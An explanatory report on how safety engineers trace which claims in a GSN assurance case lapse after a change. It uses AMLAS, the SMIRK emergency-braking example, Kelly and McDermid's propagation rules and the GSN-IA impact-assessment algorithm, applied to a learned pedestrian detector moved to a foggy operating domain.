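# Tracing which safety claims lapse when a learned perception system meets a new operating environment

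## What an assurance case is, and the example used throughout

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers often call it a "safety case" when safety is the only property at issue. The University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)* lists nuclear power, defence, railways, cars, medical devices and the process industries among the fields where regulation relies on such cases. The developer writes the case, independent assessors look for flaws in it, and a regulator or operator then decides whether the system may go into service. The developer must then keep the case current for as long as the system runs.

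The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), written by volunteers in the Assurance Case Working Group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines an assurance case as an argument that something will work as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". An operator who moves an approved system to a new environment therefore lacks a complete argument that it will work as intended there, though much of the old argument probably still holds. To find out which parts hold, safety engineers follow the recorded links from whatever changed to the claims that depend on it. They developed this method for systems whose behaviour somebody had specified. It is less clear how well the method works when part of the system learned its behaviour from examples and the main evidence is a test score.

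### The notation

Safety cases used to consist almost entirely of prose, and a reader of a long prose case has trouble seeing which conclusion rests on which test. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at York began developing in the early 1990s, draws the argument as a graph. It has six kinds of element:

- A goal (a rectangle) holds a claim, for example that a system can tolerate the failure of any single component.
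- A strategy (a parallelogram) explains how a claim follows from the claims below it, for example by taking each hazard in turn.
- A solution (a circle) points to a piece of evidence, such as a test report.
- A context gives the scope of a claim or defines its terms.
- An assumption (an oval marked A) is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support.
- A justification (an oval marked J) gives the reason for a choice, for example that an industry standard permits it.

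Two kinds of arrow join these elements. SupportedBy, called SolvedBy in early papers, runs from a claim to the claims or evidence beneath it, sometimes by way of a strategy. InContextOf runs from a claim or strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. If G1 has SupportedBy links to G2 and G3, the argument is that G2 and G3 together are enough to establish G1. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group treats those links as a single indivisible inference, so the diagram doesn't show how much of G1 would still hold if G3 were lost. Loops are not allowed, since a claim in a loop would support itself. An element can have several parents, so one test report may support several claims.

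A context or assumption attached to a goal applies to the whole argument beneath that goal, so the author doesn't have to redraw it lower down. An operating environment that appears once, at the top of the diagram, therefore applies to everything below it, even though the diagram shows only one arrow. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

GSN shows readers clearly where they can challenge an argument, but it does not make the argument good. The working group says explicitly that the notation documents what an author asserts and does not establish that the assertion is true.

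### Learned perception and the operating domain

A perception component turns sensor input, such as camera images, into detections of objects such as pedestrians and stop signs. To build a learned perception component, developers collect images, people label the objects in them, and an algorithm adjusts a model until its output comes close to the labels, so nobody writes the detection rules. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe this formally in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. The training set holds *n* pairs (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), where *x* is an image and *y* its label. Some unknown function *y* = *f*(*x*) produced the labels, and training searches for a function *h* that approximates *f*, in the hope that *h* also works on images outside the set. The inputs are large, with over 6 million values in one high-definition video frame. In the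 detector they describe, one stage draws boxes around likely objects and the next labels each box. Either stage can fail, so the detector may miss a stop sign, or find a speed sign and read 30 as 60.

A written specification defines what ordinary software should do, but for a detector the data set largely fills that role. Paterson and colleagues point out that no one can list every input the detector might encounter, because there is no fixed limit to what can appear on a street.

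Engineers can, however, limit where the component has to work. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work; the vehicle industry calls it the operational design domain, or ODD. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) quotes the industry's definition, which includes weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic and road features. The paper's example domain is British roads in daylight, in variable weather. A narrower domain leaves fewer inputs for the component to handle, but the vehicle then needs some way to stay out of the excluded conditions. A situation is one combination of conditions within the domain, such as fog at dawn.

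### How a test score differs from a proof or a fault tree

A proof about a program, for example that it never divides by zero, covers every input that satisfies the proof's premises, whether or not that input resembles earlier ones.

A fault tree begins with a hazard and works down through the combinations of component failures that could cause it. Suppose a brake fails only if two independent pumps both fail, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000 over a year. The brake then has a 1 in a million probability of failing that year. If the supplier changes one of the pumps, an engineer finds that pump in the tree, enters the new figure and recalculates. Fault trees also have premises about the environment (cold may make both pumps more likely to fail, so that their failures are no longer independent), but an engineer can usually tell which branch each premise belongs to.

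The usual evidence for a detector is a score such as recall, the share of objects present that the detector finds. For pedestrians, recall is TP / (TP + FN), where TP is the number found and FN is the number missed. The score summarises how one model did on one collection of images. It isn't divided into separate claims, so an engineer who learns that the vehicle will meet fog cannot find the part that depends on visibility and correct it. Applying the score to the street also requires assuming that the street resembles the test images in every respect that matters to the model, and usually nobody has a complete list of those respects. Machine-learning researchers call a difference between the test data and the data in use a distribution shift, and some kinds of shift undermine an old score more than others.

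### How developers build such a case: AMLAS and SMIRK

AMLAS is a method for building an assurance case around a learned component, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). It has six stages:

1. Scoping: what the component must do for the safety of the whole system, and in what environment.
2. Safety requirements for the model, in terms that a developer can measure.
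3. Data management: what the training and test data must contain, and whether they do.
4. Model learning.
5. Verification, on data that played no part in development.
6. Deployment in the full system.

Each stage ends with a GSN pattern, an argument template that developers complete with their own documents and results. The top claim is that the component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment, and a description of that environment is attached as context. The claim also rests on an explicit assumption that the requirements are correct. AMLAS offers no support for that assumption, because the hazard analysis belongs to the safety case for the whole system. Results from one stage can also require changes to another. For example, if verification reveals conditions in which the model fails, the developers may have to return to the data or the requirements.

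The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* links to worked examples on satellite wildfire detection, sepsis treatment, and emergency braking for pedestrians. The braking system, SMIRK, is unusually easy to inspect because Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, its 185 GB of images and its complete safety case with *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle.

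When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds, a learned detector examines the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second learned model, the monitor, compares that part of the image with the training data and blocks the braking if the match is poor. Otherwise, SMIRK checks the detection against simple rules, such as that a pedestrian must be on the ground. If the detection passes, the car brakes as hard as it can.

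The operating domain is deliberately narrow. The road is a single lane of asphalt through open green fields, with clear markings and a gravel shoulder. The car drives at up to 70 km/h and meets no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a constant direction at a constant speed below 15 km/h. It is daytime, the weather is clear, the sun is overhead and the sensors are clean. Even so, the case contains 34 documents, data sets and other items of evidence.

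The top requirement is that SMIRK brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Participants in a hazard workshop identified two ways to violate it: missing a pedestrian, and braking for something else ("ghost braking"). The team turned these into numerical limits, adapting most of them from Gauerhof and colleagues and reusing a 93% accuracy figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Engineers who had not helped develop the model then tested it on 208,884 simulated images that the developers had set aside.

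| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians per image, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector fails the limit on false detections without the monitor but passes easily with it. The monitor also raises the share of missed pedestrians about eighteenfold (second row), though that share stays within its limit. The first row understates the detector's performance because the denominator includes images with no pedestrians. Over the images that contain one, recall within 80 m is 99.9% for the detector alone and 98.0% with the monitor.

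Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row gives some reason for doubt. They first state the requirement as allowing two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the results table applies a limit of 3%. The complete system's rate of 2.3% meets only the looser limit. Recall was also below average for pedestrians partly outside the camera's view, at 84% without the monitor and 78% with it.

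The team also tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, which they chose from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions to cover every pair of conditions. SMIRK braked every time and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. In 13 other encounters, with cones, cubes and other shapes, SMIRK never braked.

SMIRK's table of documents lists the description of the operating domain as an input to stages 1 and 6 only. But the data requirements in stage 3 also depend heavily on it. For instance, every image must show a road environment that matches the domain. If the environment changed, an engineer who relied on that table alone to find what depends on the domain would miss the data.

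The other detail is that the final monitor runs only after the detector has reported a pedestrian. The team first gave the monitor the whole camera image, and that version showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog. But it could not reliably reject cones and cubes, so the team narrowed its input to the pixels around each detection. So if fog hides a pedestrian from the detector, the monitor gets no image to check.

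### A delivery vehicle and two towns

SMIRK is too large to use as an example throughout, and nobody has moved it to a new operating environment, so this report uses a smaller, invented case. A company runs a low-speed delivery vehicle that spots pedestrians with a camera and a learned detector. The regulator has approved it for town A, which has mostly clear days and some rainy nights. The company now wants to use it in town B, which also has fog at dawn.

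The argument for the detector in town A has one top claim and five claims beneath it:

- G1: the detector is safe enough in the operating domain. Context C1 is the definition of that domain.
- G2: the required recall is the right one. The evidence, Sn1, is a hazard analysis that reasons from speeds, stopping distances and the behaviour of pedestrians to how often the detector can afford to miss someone.
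- G3: the data cover the domain. Sn2 is a coverage report, which counts the images for each situation.
- G4: recall meets the requirement. Sn3 is the test results, and assumption A1 is that the test data resemble operation.
- G5: the deployed model is the tested one and runs in time. Sn4 consists of integrity checks, which compare the installed file with the tested file, and measurements of the delay on the vehicle's own computer.
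- G6: the vehicle notices unfamiliar inputs and stops. Sn5 is a set of tests of the monitor that does the noticing.

G1 has SupportedBy links to G2 through G6 and depends on all five. C1 is attached to G1, so it applies to the entire argument. A1 is attached to G4 and covers only G4 and the test results beneath it. The layout is a condensed version of AMLAS. G2 corresponds roughly to the first two stages plus the hazard analysis that AMLAS leaves to the wider safety case, G3 to the data stage, G4 to verification, and G5 and G6 to deployment. Model learning has no separate claim. The safe response also differs from SMIRK's. Here it is to stop, while SMIRK's is to refrain from braking and leave the driver to respond.

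The five bodies of evidence differ in kind. An integrity check either passes or fails, and its result is the same in both towns. The test results are a score on a particular set of images, and the set used in town A contained no fog. Because of these differences, the company hopes to redo only the evidence that fog affects and keep the rest.

### Lapsed and false

A claim lapses when its evidence no longer supports it. G4 lapses once the company adds fog at dawn to C1, because G4 then also covers recall in fog, and Sn3 contains no evidence about that.

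G4 may still be true. Suppose the fog in town B is thin and a test there would show recall comfortably above the requirement. Then the detector has been good enough all along, but the company has no grounds for saying so until someone runs that test. Once someone does, G4 regains its support without any change to the detector.

GSN can show the difference. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021), a set of slides on the third version of the notation, marks a defeated claim with a cross over the goal and a defeated inference with a cross over the SupportedBy link. When G4 lapses, the cross belongs on the link between G4 and Sn3. The goal stays unmarked until someone has evidence that recall in fog is too low.

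Conversely, a claim can be false while its evidence looks sound. If the people who labelled town A's test images overlooked pedestrians in dark coats, the test did not count it as an error when the detector missed them too, so Sn3 has overstated recall from the start. The change of town did not cause this error, so an engineer who follows the links from that change has no particular reason to find it.

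The remedies differ as well. If G4 is false in fog, the company needs a better detector, a slower vehicle or a domain without fog. If the claim has merely lapsed, the company needs to test on some foggy mornings and keep the vehicle parked at dawn until it has the results.

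## How a change is traced through a GSN argument

In an argument with five claims, it is easy to see that fog bears on the test results but not on the integrity checks. Real cases are much larger. Even SMIRK's has 34 items of evidence, too many for an engineer to keep in mind when working out what a change has undermined.

Regulators have long told operators to revise a safety case when something changes, but have offered little advice on how. Kelly and McDermid (1999), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, proposed a method based on GSN. They drew partly on conversations with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, who had found that a change that looked minor could matter a great deal, that its knock-on effects were hard to find in long documents, and that the original authors had often not written down their assumptions. Later researchers have mostly built on this method or compared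 their own with it. In *Safety Case Maintenance*, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima reviewed 26 approaches from 2000 to 2020, taking their basic distinctions from Kelly and McDermid. They also found that engineers in industry still did the work by hand.

The idea comes from configuration management, the practice of listing a system's parts and their connections so that nobody replaces one part without checking the others. Kelly and McDermid treat the argument as such a system. Each element, such as a goal, solution or context, is a part, and each arrow is a connection.

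### Five steps in two phases

In the first three steps below, called the damage phase, the engineer works out what the change has undermined. In the last two, the recovery phase, the engineer restores the lost support.

1. Recognise that something in the world challenges the safety case.
2. Express the challenge in GSN terms, as doubt about particular elements of the diagram.
3. Propagate the challenge along the arrows to find the claims it may affect.
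4. Choose a recovery action.
5. Recover the damaged part of the argument.

Step 1 happens outside the diagram. Whoever writes a safety case takes the requirements, the evidence and the context as given, but any of them can change later. For example, after a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air airliner, the authorities added a requirement about inadvertent deployment. Operators of Britain's Magnox nuclear reactors wanted to run them for longer than the original safety cases had assumed. Service records may also show that a component fails more often than its designers predicted.

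Other challenges are easy to overlook. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in the cabs of British trains. If it sounds more often than necessary, drivers may get used to cancelling it without thinking. That would undermine the safety case's assumption, perhaps an unwritten one, that drivers would heed the alarm, even though nobody has modified the train.

In step 2, the engineer identifies which elements at the edges of the diagram the change contradicts. These elements are the top requirements, the solutions and the contextual elements. For example, if service records contradict the failure rates in a fault tree, they challenge the solution that cites the tree. An airline's wish to fly an aircraft outside its operating limits challenges the context that defines those limits.

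Kelly and McDermid mark a challenged element with a cross, which means only that somebody doubts it. The current GSN standard reserves the cross for defeated elements and shows a challenge as a dashed arrow.

### The propagation rules

Step 3 uses two sets of rules. The first applies when a goal, strategy or solution changes. Three kinds of link then come into question:

- its links to its parents, because it may no longer support them;
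- its links to the elements beneath it, because they may no longer be what it needs;
- its links to its context, because the context may no longer fit.

A top goal has no parents and a solution has nothing beneath it, so for these the list is shorter.

The other set applies when a context, assumption or justification changes. In that case, the change puts whole elements in question:

- every goal, strategy or solution that cites the changed item;
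- every element below those, because it inherits the item.

The engineer then applies the first set of rules to each of these elements. Under the current standard of the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, a changed justification would no longer affect everything below it, because a justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

The two sets can differ greatly in reach, as the delivery vehicle's argument shows. Suppose the company finds that the clock it used to measure the detector's delay ran slow. That challenges Sn4, which contains those measurements. The doubt moves up to G5, the claim about the deployed model, and from there to the top claim, G1. The company doesn't need to reopen the hazard analysis or the recall test. But if it changes C1, the definition of the operating domain, the rules put the entire argument in question, because everything in it inherits C1.

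Even the first set of rules requires judgement. If doubt automatically spread across every link it covers, it would go up from G5 to G1 and then down into G2, G3, G4 and G6, so every change would put the whole diagram in question. Kelly and McDermid avoid this by having the engineer decide, link by link, whether the doubt carries across. They call the rules pessimistic because the rules identify possible effects, and the engineer must establish which are actual. Wrongly deciding that a link is unaffected can hide any effects beyond it, so they advise engineers to record the reason for each such decision next to the element concerned.

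Their software, the Safety Argument Manager, prompts the engineer to consider every possible effect but lets the engineer choose which path to follow. They found such a tool vital for all but trivial examples. Later tools narrow the set of marked elements, but at least one recent method still relies on an engineer to remove the false positives by hand, according to *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025).

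### A flaw in a timing tool

Kelly and McDermid work through an example about a reactor trip system, the computer that shuts a nuclear reactor down when its measurements become dangerous. The claim at issue, G.TIM, is that the system always responds in less than 5 seconds. Four claims support it:

- G.TIM.DS: the design is simple enough that the worst-case response time has a bound, which engineers can readily find by timing tests or by analysing the code.
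- G.TIM.STATIC: the worst case, according to an analysis of the code, is 2.7 seconds.
- G.TIM.TEST: the worst time that anyone measured is 2.4 seconds.
- G.TIM.FS: the system detects excessive or infinite loops.

Two subclaims support the 2.7-second claim. G.TIM.STATIC.1 is the claim that static analysis, which examines the program without running it, has found the slowest path through the code. G.TIM.STATIC.2 is the claim that engineers have determined the delays at input and output. The solution Sn3, which holds the results of the timing analysis, supports G.TIM.STATIC.1. Assumption A10 is that the analysis used the correct time for each instruction.

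In step 1, someone discovers a flaw in the static analysis tool after the safety case has been accepted. In step 2, the engineer checks the elements around the edge of the diagram and finds that the flaw concerns Sn3. In step 3, the engineer traces the doubt from Sn3 through G.TIM.STATIC.1 and G.TIM.STATIC to G.TIM.

The test result doesn't come from the faulty tool, and 2.4 seconds is less than half of the limit, so G.TIM may still have enough support, although less than before. The test covers only the runs that somebody timed, whereas the analysis was supposed to cover every path through the program. For the test to support the claim alone, the engineer has to rely on the simplicity of the design and the 2.6 seconds between the worst measured time and the limit to rule out a much slower path that the testers never triggered.

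Step 4 is choosing a remedy. Kelly and McDermid suggest asking, in general, whether a weaker requirement, a narrower context or additional evidence would make the argument hold again. For the trip system, they consider leaving the damage unrepaired and relying on the tests, which they say would make the argument weaker and more questionable. The operator could also postpone the repair and deal with several changes together, or the engineer could discard the analysis and build a different argument under G.TIM. They prefer to correct the tool and run the same analysis again, because the tool was the only thing wrong with the argument.

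Before making the proposed repair, the engineer treats it as another change and traces its effects through the diagram again. Rerunning the analysis need not damage anything else, but the engineer now has reason to check A10, because the new run will be worthless if it uses wrong instruction times.

Suppose the corrected tool gives a worst case of 2.9 seconds. In step 5, the engineer starts at G.TIM, which needs no change because 2.9 seconds is still below 5. The figure in G.TIM.STATIC has to change from 2.7 to 2.9. The wording of G.TIM.STATIC.1 is still right, since it is only the claim that the analysis has found the slowest path. Sn3 must refer to the new results.

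The damage spread up the diagram because when evidence fails, the claim directly above it loses support first, and then that claim's parent. The repair worked down from the top because the elements above a claim determine what it must show. The 5-second limit determines whether 2.9 seconds is good enough, and G.TIM.STATIC sets what the analysis has to deliver. An engineer who started the repair at the bottom could spend weeks restoring evidence for a claim that then had to be replaced.

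A repair can also damage other parts of the argument. If the corrected analysis had given 6 seconds, the designers would have had to speed up the program, and the new code might have undermined evidence elsewhere in the safety case. Kelly and McDermid therefore expect some changes to take several passes through both phases.

### Safety margins and diverse evidence

The change had little effect on the trip system's safety argument because the developers had argued for more than they needed to. Kelly and McDermid recommend two ways of doing this deliberately.

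A safety margin exists where a supporting claim exceeds what its parent requires. In their illustration, the parent claim is that a hazard has a probability below 1 in a million per year, and a fault tree puts it below 1 in 10 million. If new data make the fault tree's estimate five times worse, the supporting claim changes but the parent claim still holds. They compare the margin to a car's "crumple zone", which absorbs the impact before it reaches the passengers.

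*Safety Cases for Software Application Reuse*, by Fenelon, Kelly and McDermid, describes the same idea in a forerunner of the method. It treats goals as barriers, so if a goal is still met after a change, the effects of the change go no further. The paper applies this to the safety case for a trip system at the Dungeness B nuclear power station. One change reduced how far the temperature sensors could disagree before the system tripped. That could only make the reactor trip more often, so the claim about failures to trip still held, and they traced the change no further.

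Another change raised the temperature at which the system tripped. This was harder to contain because nobody had experience of running the reactor between the old and new temperatures. They thought the most likely remedy was a period of operation under stricter monitoring, which might justify a new division of the permitted failure probability between high-temperature and low-temperature trips. The claim about high-temperature trips would change, but the claim above it, about all failures to trip, would still hold and act as the barrier.

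A margin helps only when the engineer knows the new figure. In another of Kelly and McDermid's examples, the requirement is a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 per year, and the fault tree's estimate is 0.13 in 1,000, a more than sevenfold margin. When experience in service casts doubt on the component data behind the estimate, they still trace the damage all the way to the top claim, because the estimate has lost its support and the engineer has no new figure to compare with the limit.

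The trip system was in the same position while its analysis was in doubt. The margin between 2.7 and 5 seconds could not protect G.TIM then, because the 2.7 figure might have been wrong. The separate test did protect it, and the margin became useful again only once the corrected tool had produced a figure of 2.9 seconds.

That separate test is an example of diverse evidence, where each of several lines of support is sufficient alone. Bishop and Bloomfield (1998) recommended the same approach a year earlier in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, because a claim supported by independent arguments can survive a flaw in any one of them. (Kelly and McDermid took the details of the reactor example from a manual by Adelard, the London consultancy where Bishop and Bloomfield worked.) The protection depends on the arguments being independent, since two analyses by the same tool would both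 have failed here.

The arrows in a GSN diagram don't show which claims have a spare. G.TIM would have the same four arrows beneath it if it needed every one of its supporting claims. The engineer has to find out which claims have spares from the text of the claims or from somebody who knows the system. The working group leaves experts to judge whether a defeat should spread to the claims above.

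### Dependencies that the graph leaves out

Kelly and McDermid acknowledge two main limits to their method besides its reliance on the engineer's judgement. One is that the diagram may not match the safety case document. An engineer who traces a change correctly through the diagram can still miss a paragraph that the diagram doesn't represent, so they suggest labelling each goal with the section of the document that states it.

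The more serious limit is that GSN cannot show when one piece of evidence depends on another. Engineers often produce a table of the ways in which each component can fail, how often, and with what effect (a failure modes and effects analysis), and then use its failure rates in a fault tree. If somebody corrects a rate in the table, the fault tree must be corrected too. In the diagram, the table and the fault tree are separate solutions, and GSN has no arrow from one solution to another. Kelly and McDermid propose resolving such effects before using the diagram, with the help of a separate model that records which evidence feeds into which.

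If the trip system's testers had used the static analysis to choose which inputs to time, a flaw that hid the slowest path from the analysis could also have hidden it from the tests. The diagram would have looked the same, even though the 2.4-second result would have been much weaker support than it seemed.

### Selective invalidation and its four premises

The attraction of tracing is a promise that can be called selective invalidation: a change removes support only from the claims that depend on what changed, so the engineer can leave the others alone. Kelly and McDermid don't set this out as a formal argument, but anyone who relies on it needs four premises:

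- P1: every dependency that matters is in the record.
- P2: the engineer can state the change as a challenge to particular recorded items.
- P3: a claim keeps its support as long as nothing has challenged its recorded dependencies.
- P4: the engineer can repair a damaged claim without disturbing the others.

P2 gives the engineer a place to start, and the engineer then uses the propagation rules to find the claims that may be affected. If P1 and P3 are true, every claim outside that set still has its support. If P4 is also true, those claims will still have their support after the repair. All four are plausible for the trip system.

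In P1, the program's response time depends on which instructions it runs, how long each one takes, and the delays at input and output. Engineers can list these, and the diagram has a place for each of them. A simple design makes it less likely, but not impossible, that they have forgotten something. Fenelon and colleagues expected their method to break down when a change ran into an unstated assumption. They thought this could happen at the first change, or could still not have happened after several hundred.

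P2 is easy to satisfy here because the flaw is in one tool, whose single set of results appears in the diagram as Sn3. It would be much harder to find the right element for the train drivers who gradually stop paying attention to their buzzer.

P3, a premise about evidence, would be false if a claim could lose support without any recorded item being at fault. For ordinary software, engineers can often check that this hasn't happened. Fenelon and colleagues imagine an operator who raises a reactor's trip temperature by one degree. If the recompiled program is bit-for-bit identical to the old one except for that number, the old test results still apply. But if the number goes from 127 to 128, the compiler may use different instructions for the comparison, and the old results no longer carry over directly. The engineer can tell which case applies by comparing the two compiled files. In the timing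 example, P3 means that the 2.4-second measurement is as strong as evidence after the flaw is discovered as it was before, which is reasonable provided the tests did not depend on the tool.

Fenelon and colleagues were more cautious about statistical evidence. They warned that a new environment may place a different mix of demands on software and so invalidate its existing reliability figures, even if the software is unchanged. None of the changes they analysed at Dungeness B tested an argument of that kind.

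For P4, the repair is to rerun one analysis with a corrected tool. The program, the hardware and the tests stay the same. The worst case rises by 0.2 seconds, G.TIM.STATIC and Sn3 need new text, and nothing from G.TIM upwards has to change.

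## Claims that may be affected and claims that are

Tracing gives an engineer a list of claims that a change may have undermined. If the company adds fog at dawn to its operating domain, listing the integrity checks on the installed model would be a false alarm, because those checks give the same result in both towns. Leaving out G4, the claim about recall, would be a miss.

A tracing method is sound if it never misses a claim that has lapsed, and precise if most of the claims it marks have lapsed. Marking a claim that still holds wastes an engineer's time. Missing a lapsed claim is worse, because an unsupported claim stays in a safety case that everyone believes is up to date. Suppose a change undermines 10 of the 200 claims in a large safety case. A method that marks 40 claims, including all 10, is sound, but only a quarter of its marks are right. If another method marks 12 claims, including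 9 of the 10, three quarters of its marks are right, but it leaves one unsupported claim in force.

Soundness alone is of little use, because a method can achieve it by marking all 200 claims, which leaves the engineer with as much to check as before. Jaradat and Bate, in *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk*, point out that developers who don't understand a change's impact check more than they need to, which makes maintenance more expensive. Too many false alarms may also be dangerous, because an engineer who has dismissed 150 marks in a row may dismiss the next one out of habit, as train drivers do with a buzzer that sounds too often.

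### GSN-IA

Kokaly, Salay and colleagues (2017), in *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems*, automated much of the tracing with an algorithm called GSN-IA (for "impact assessment"). It needs models of the system before and after the change, a list of the parts that engineers added, deleted or modified, and the GSN argument. It also needs trace links, which connect parts of the system to the elements of the argument that refer to them. It then works as follows:

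1. Keep a separate set of the trace links that are still valid in the new system.
2. Slice the system models. In the old model, start from the deleted and modified parts and collect every part that the change could reach through a dependency. Do the same in the new model, starting from the added and modified parts.
3. Follow the trace links from both slices into the argument. Every element at the end of a link needs rechecking.
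4. Follow the links again, but only from the deleted and modified parts themselves. The elements at the end of these links may need revising.
5. Spread the doubt through the argument. From each element that needs revising, mark its immediate dependents for rechecking, by rules adapted from Kelly and McDermid's. If the element is a context, these include everything that inherits it. Then work upwards from everything marked so far, from evidence to claims and from claims to the claims above them, until there is nothing new to mark.
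6. Label each element "revise", "recheck" or "reuse".

"Revise" means the text may be out of date. For instance, if a programmer renames a software function that a claim mentions by name, somebody has to correct the claim. "Recheck" means the text can stay, but the claim may no longer be true or the evidence may no longer be valid. "Reuse" means the element can stay as it is.

The example is a car's powered sliding door, which must not open or close above 15 km/h. One control unit supplies the car's speed. Another, the AC ECU, receives the driver's request and powers the door's motor only if the car is slow enough. A redundant switch cuts the motor's power above 15 km/h, whatever the AC ECU does. The change is to remove this switch.

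Four claims, B3 to B6, refer to the switch, so GSN-IA labels them and their four pieces of evidence "revise". It labels four more elements "recheck", including B2, a claim about the AC ECU, which the system model connects to the switch. B1 has no trace links to the system, so GSN-IA labels it "reuse".

### What soundness depends on

GSN-IA is sound, as Kokaly and colleagues describe it, only if its inputs are complete. The slicer, which GSN-IA takes as given, must find every dependency within the system. The trace links must also be complete, and B1 may be an example of how easily one can be missed. In a later example, Kokaly and colleagues use a variant of B1 in which the speed unit sends accurate data to the AC ECU. If the original B1 was also about the AC ECU, it should have had a link to that unit and received the same "recheck" label as B2. The omission would be harmless here, since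 removing the switch doesn't alter the speed data. But a claim can be labelled "reuse" either because it is unaffected or because nobody recorded what it depends on. GSN-IA therefore relies on P1, the premise that every dependency that matters is in the record.

*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, 2014) proposes recording more dependencies by having each solution list the documents and models that went into it, with their version numbers. Software could then flag any evidence that rests on an old version. If the lists also covered the inputs to those inputs, the software could trace a fault tree back to the component tests behind its failure rates. This would supply links between pieces of evidence that cannot be drawn in GSN. But the paper is a two-page proposal that its authors had not yet implemented, and the method works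 only for inputs that somebody thinks to list. When the vehicle moves from town A to town B, the model and images behind town A's test results keep their version numbers, so the software would not flag those results unless someone had listed the town as an input.

A later proof about GSN-IA leaves these conditions in place. In *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases*, Shahin, Kokaly and Chechik (2021) extended the algorithm to families of products, such as a lane-departure system sold with or without a visual warning. They used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that one run over the whole family gives the same labels as separate runs on every product. The proof covers only this agreement. It treats the slicers as inputs, so it holds whether they are good or bad. In the paper's worked example, doubt spreads from claims down to the evidence beneath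 them, the reverse of the direction in the 2017 rules.

For the delivery vehicle, GSN-IA's result depends on whether the engineers included the operating domain in the system model. If they left it out, the move to town B produces an empty list of changes, and GSN-IA labels the entire argument "reuse". If they included it and linked it to C1, the definition of the domain, GSN-IA labels C1 "revise" and the rest of the argument, which inherits C1, "recheck".

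Even the second result depends on how a modified part is marked. In the version that Shahin and colleagues formalised, only a deleted part is marked "revise", and a modified part is marked "recheck". Under the 2017 rules, doubt about a context spreads to the claims in its scope only if the context needs revising. Combining the two would mark C1 but nothing beneath it.

Kokaly and colleagues acknowledge two other limits that matter for a new environment. GSN-IA cannot detect when an addition to the system requires a new claim. It also treats every claim as either true or false, with no degrees of confidence.

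### Reducing false alarms

Kokaly and colleagues offer six techniques for making GSN-IA more precise. To measure the benefit, they assume that a recheck takes 1 unit of effort and a revision takes 2, plus 2 for each name within a claim that may need changing. Removing the switch leads to revising four claims, which contain 14 names in total, and four pieces of evidence. With the four rechecks, the total is 2 × (4 + 14 + 4) + 4 = 48 units.

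The simplest technique links individual names, rather than whole claims, to parts of the system. In B3, the claim that the speed unit sends accurate information to the redundant switch, only the words "Redundant Switch" need attention. Each of the four claims then has one suspect name, and the total falls to 2 × (4 + 4 + 4) + 4 = 28 units. This is a large reduction, but the engineer still has the same 12 elements to deal with. Kokaly and colleagues assumed the unit values, and they didn't calculate reductions for the other five techniques.

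Two of the others reduce the number of rechecks by using knowledge about the change. If engineers rename a part consistently, they have to correct the claims that mention it but don't need to check whether those claims are still true. If a claim requires speed data to be accurate 90% of the time and new tests show it is accurate 100% of the time, the evidence has changed but the claim is at no greater risk.

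If any one of several subclaims is enough to establish the claim above, doubt about some of them need not spread upwards as long as another is unaffected. GSN's arrows don't show whether subclaims combine this way, so somebody has to record it separately. Kokaly and colleagues concede that the claim above may still deserve less confidence than before, which their algorithm cannot represent.

Another technique is to record which kinds of change matter to each claim. Suppose the software describes the door as "open" or "closed", and a programmer adds a third state, "stuck". The new state doesn't affect a claim about what happens when the door is "open", but it does affect a claim about what happens when the door is "not closed", which now includes "stuck". An expert who overlooked that difference while trying to remove a false alarm would cause the analysis to miss an affected claim. Most of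 the techniques carry this risk, and Kokaly and colleagues say that GSN-IA remains sound only if the experts' entries are correct.

The remaining technique uses the safety levels in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, which run from A to D, with D the most demanding. The original door design split a level C requirement between two independent safeguards, with B2 at level B and a claim about the switch at level A. Without the switch, B2 must meet level C alone. Its wording doesn't change, but its tests must now include a comparison of the code with the design model. Better knowledge about the change therefore adds a revision that the basic algorithm did not identify.

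### How far a failure rate can move

Engineers can also dismiss a mark if they know the damage is too small to matter. They can judge this from safety margins, which sensitivity analysis can calculate before anything changes. In *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat start from a fault tree and calculate how far each component's failure probability can rise before the whole system misses its target. They define sensitivity as Δ*B*/*B*, where *B* is the component's current failure probability and Δ*B* is the smallest increase that makes the safety requirement false. A lower value means the component can tolerate less change.

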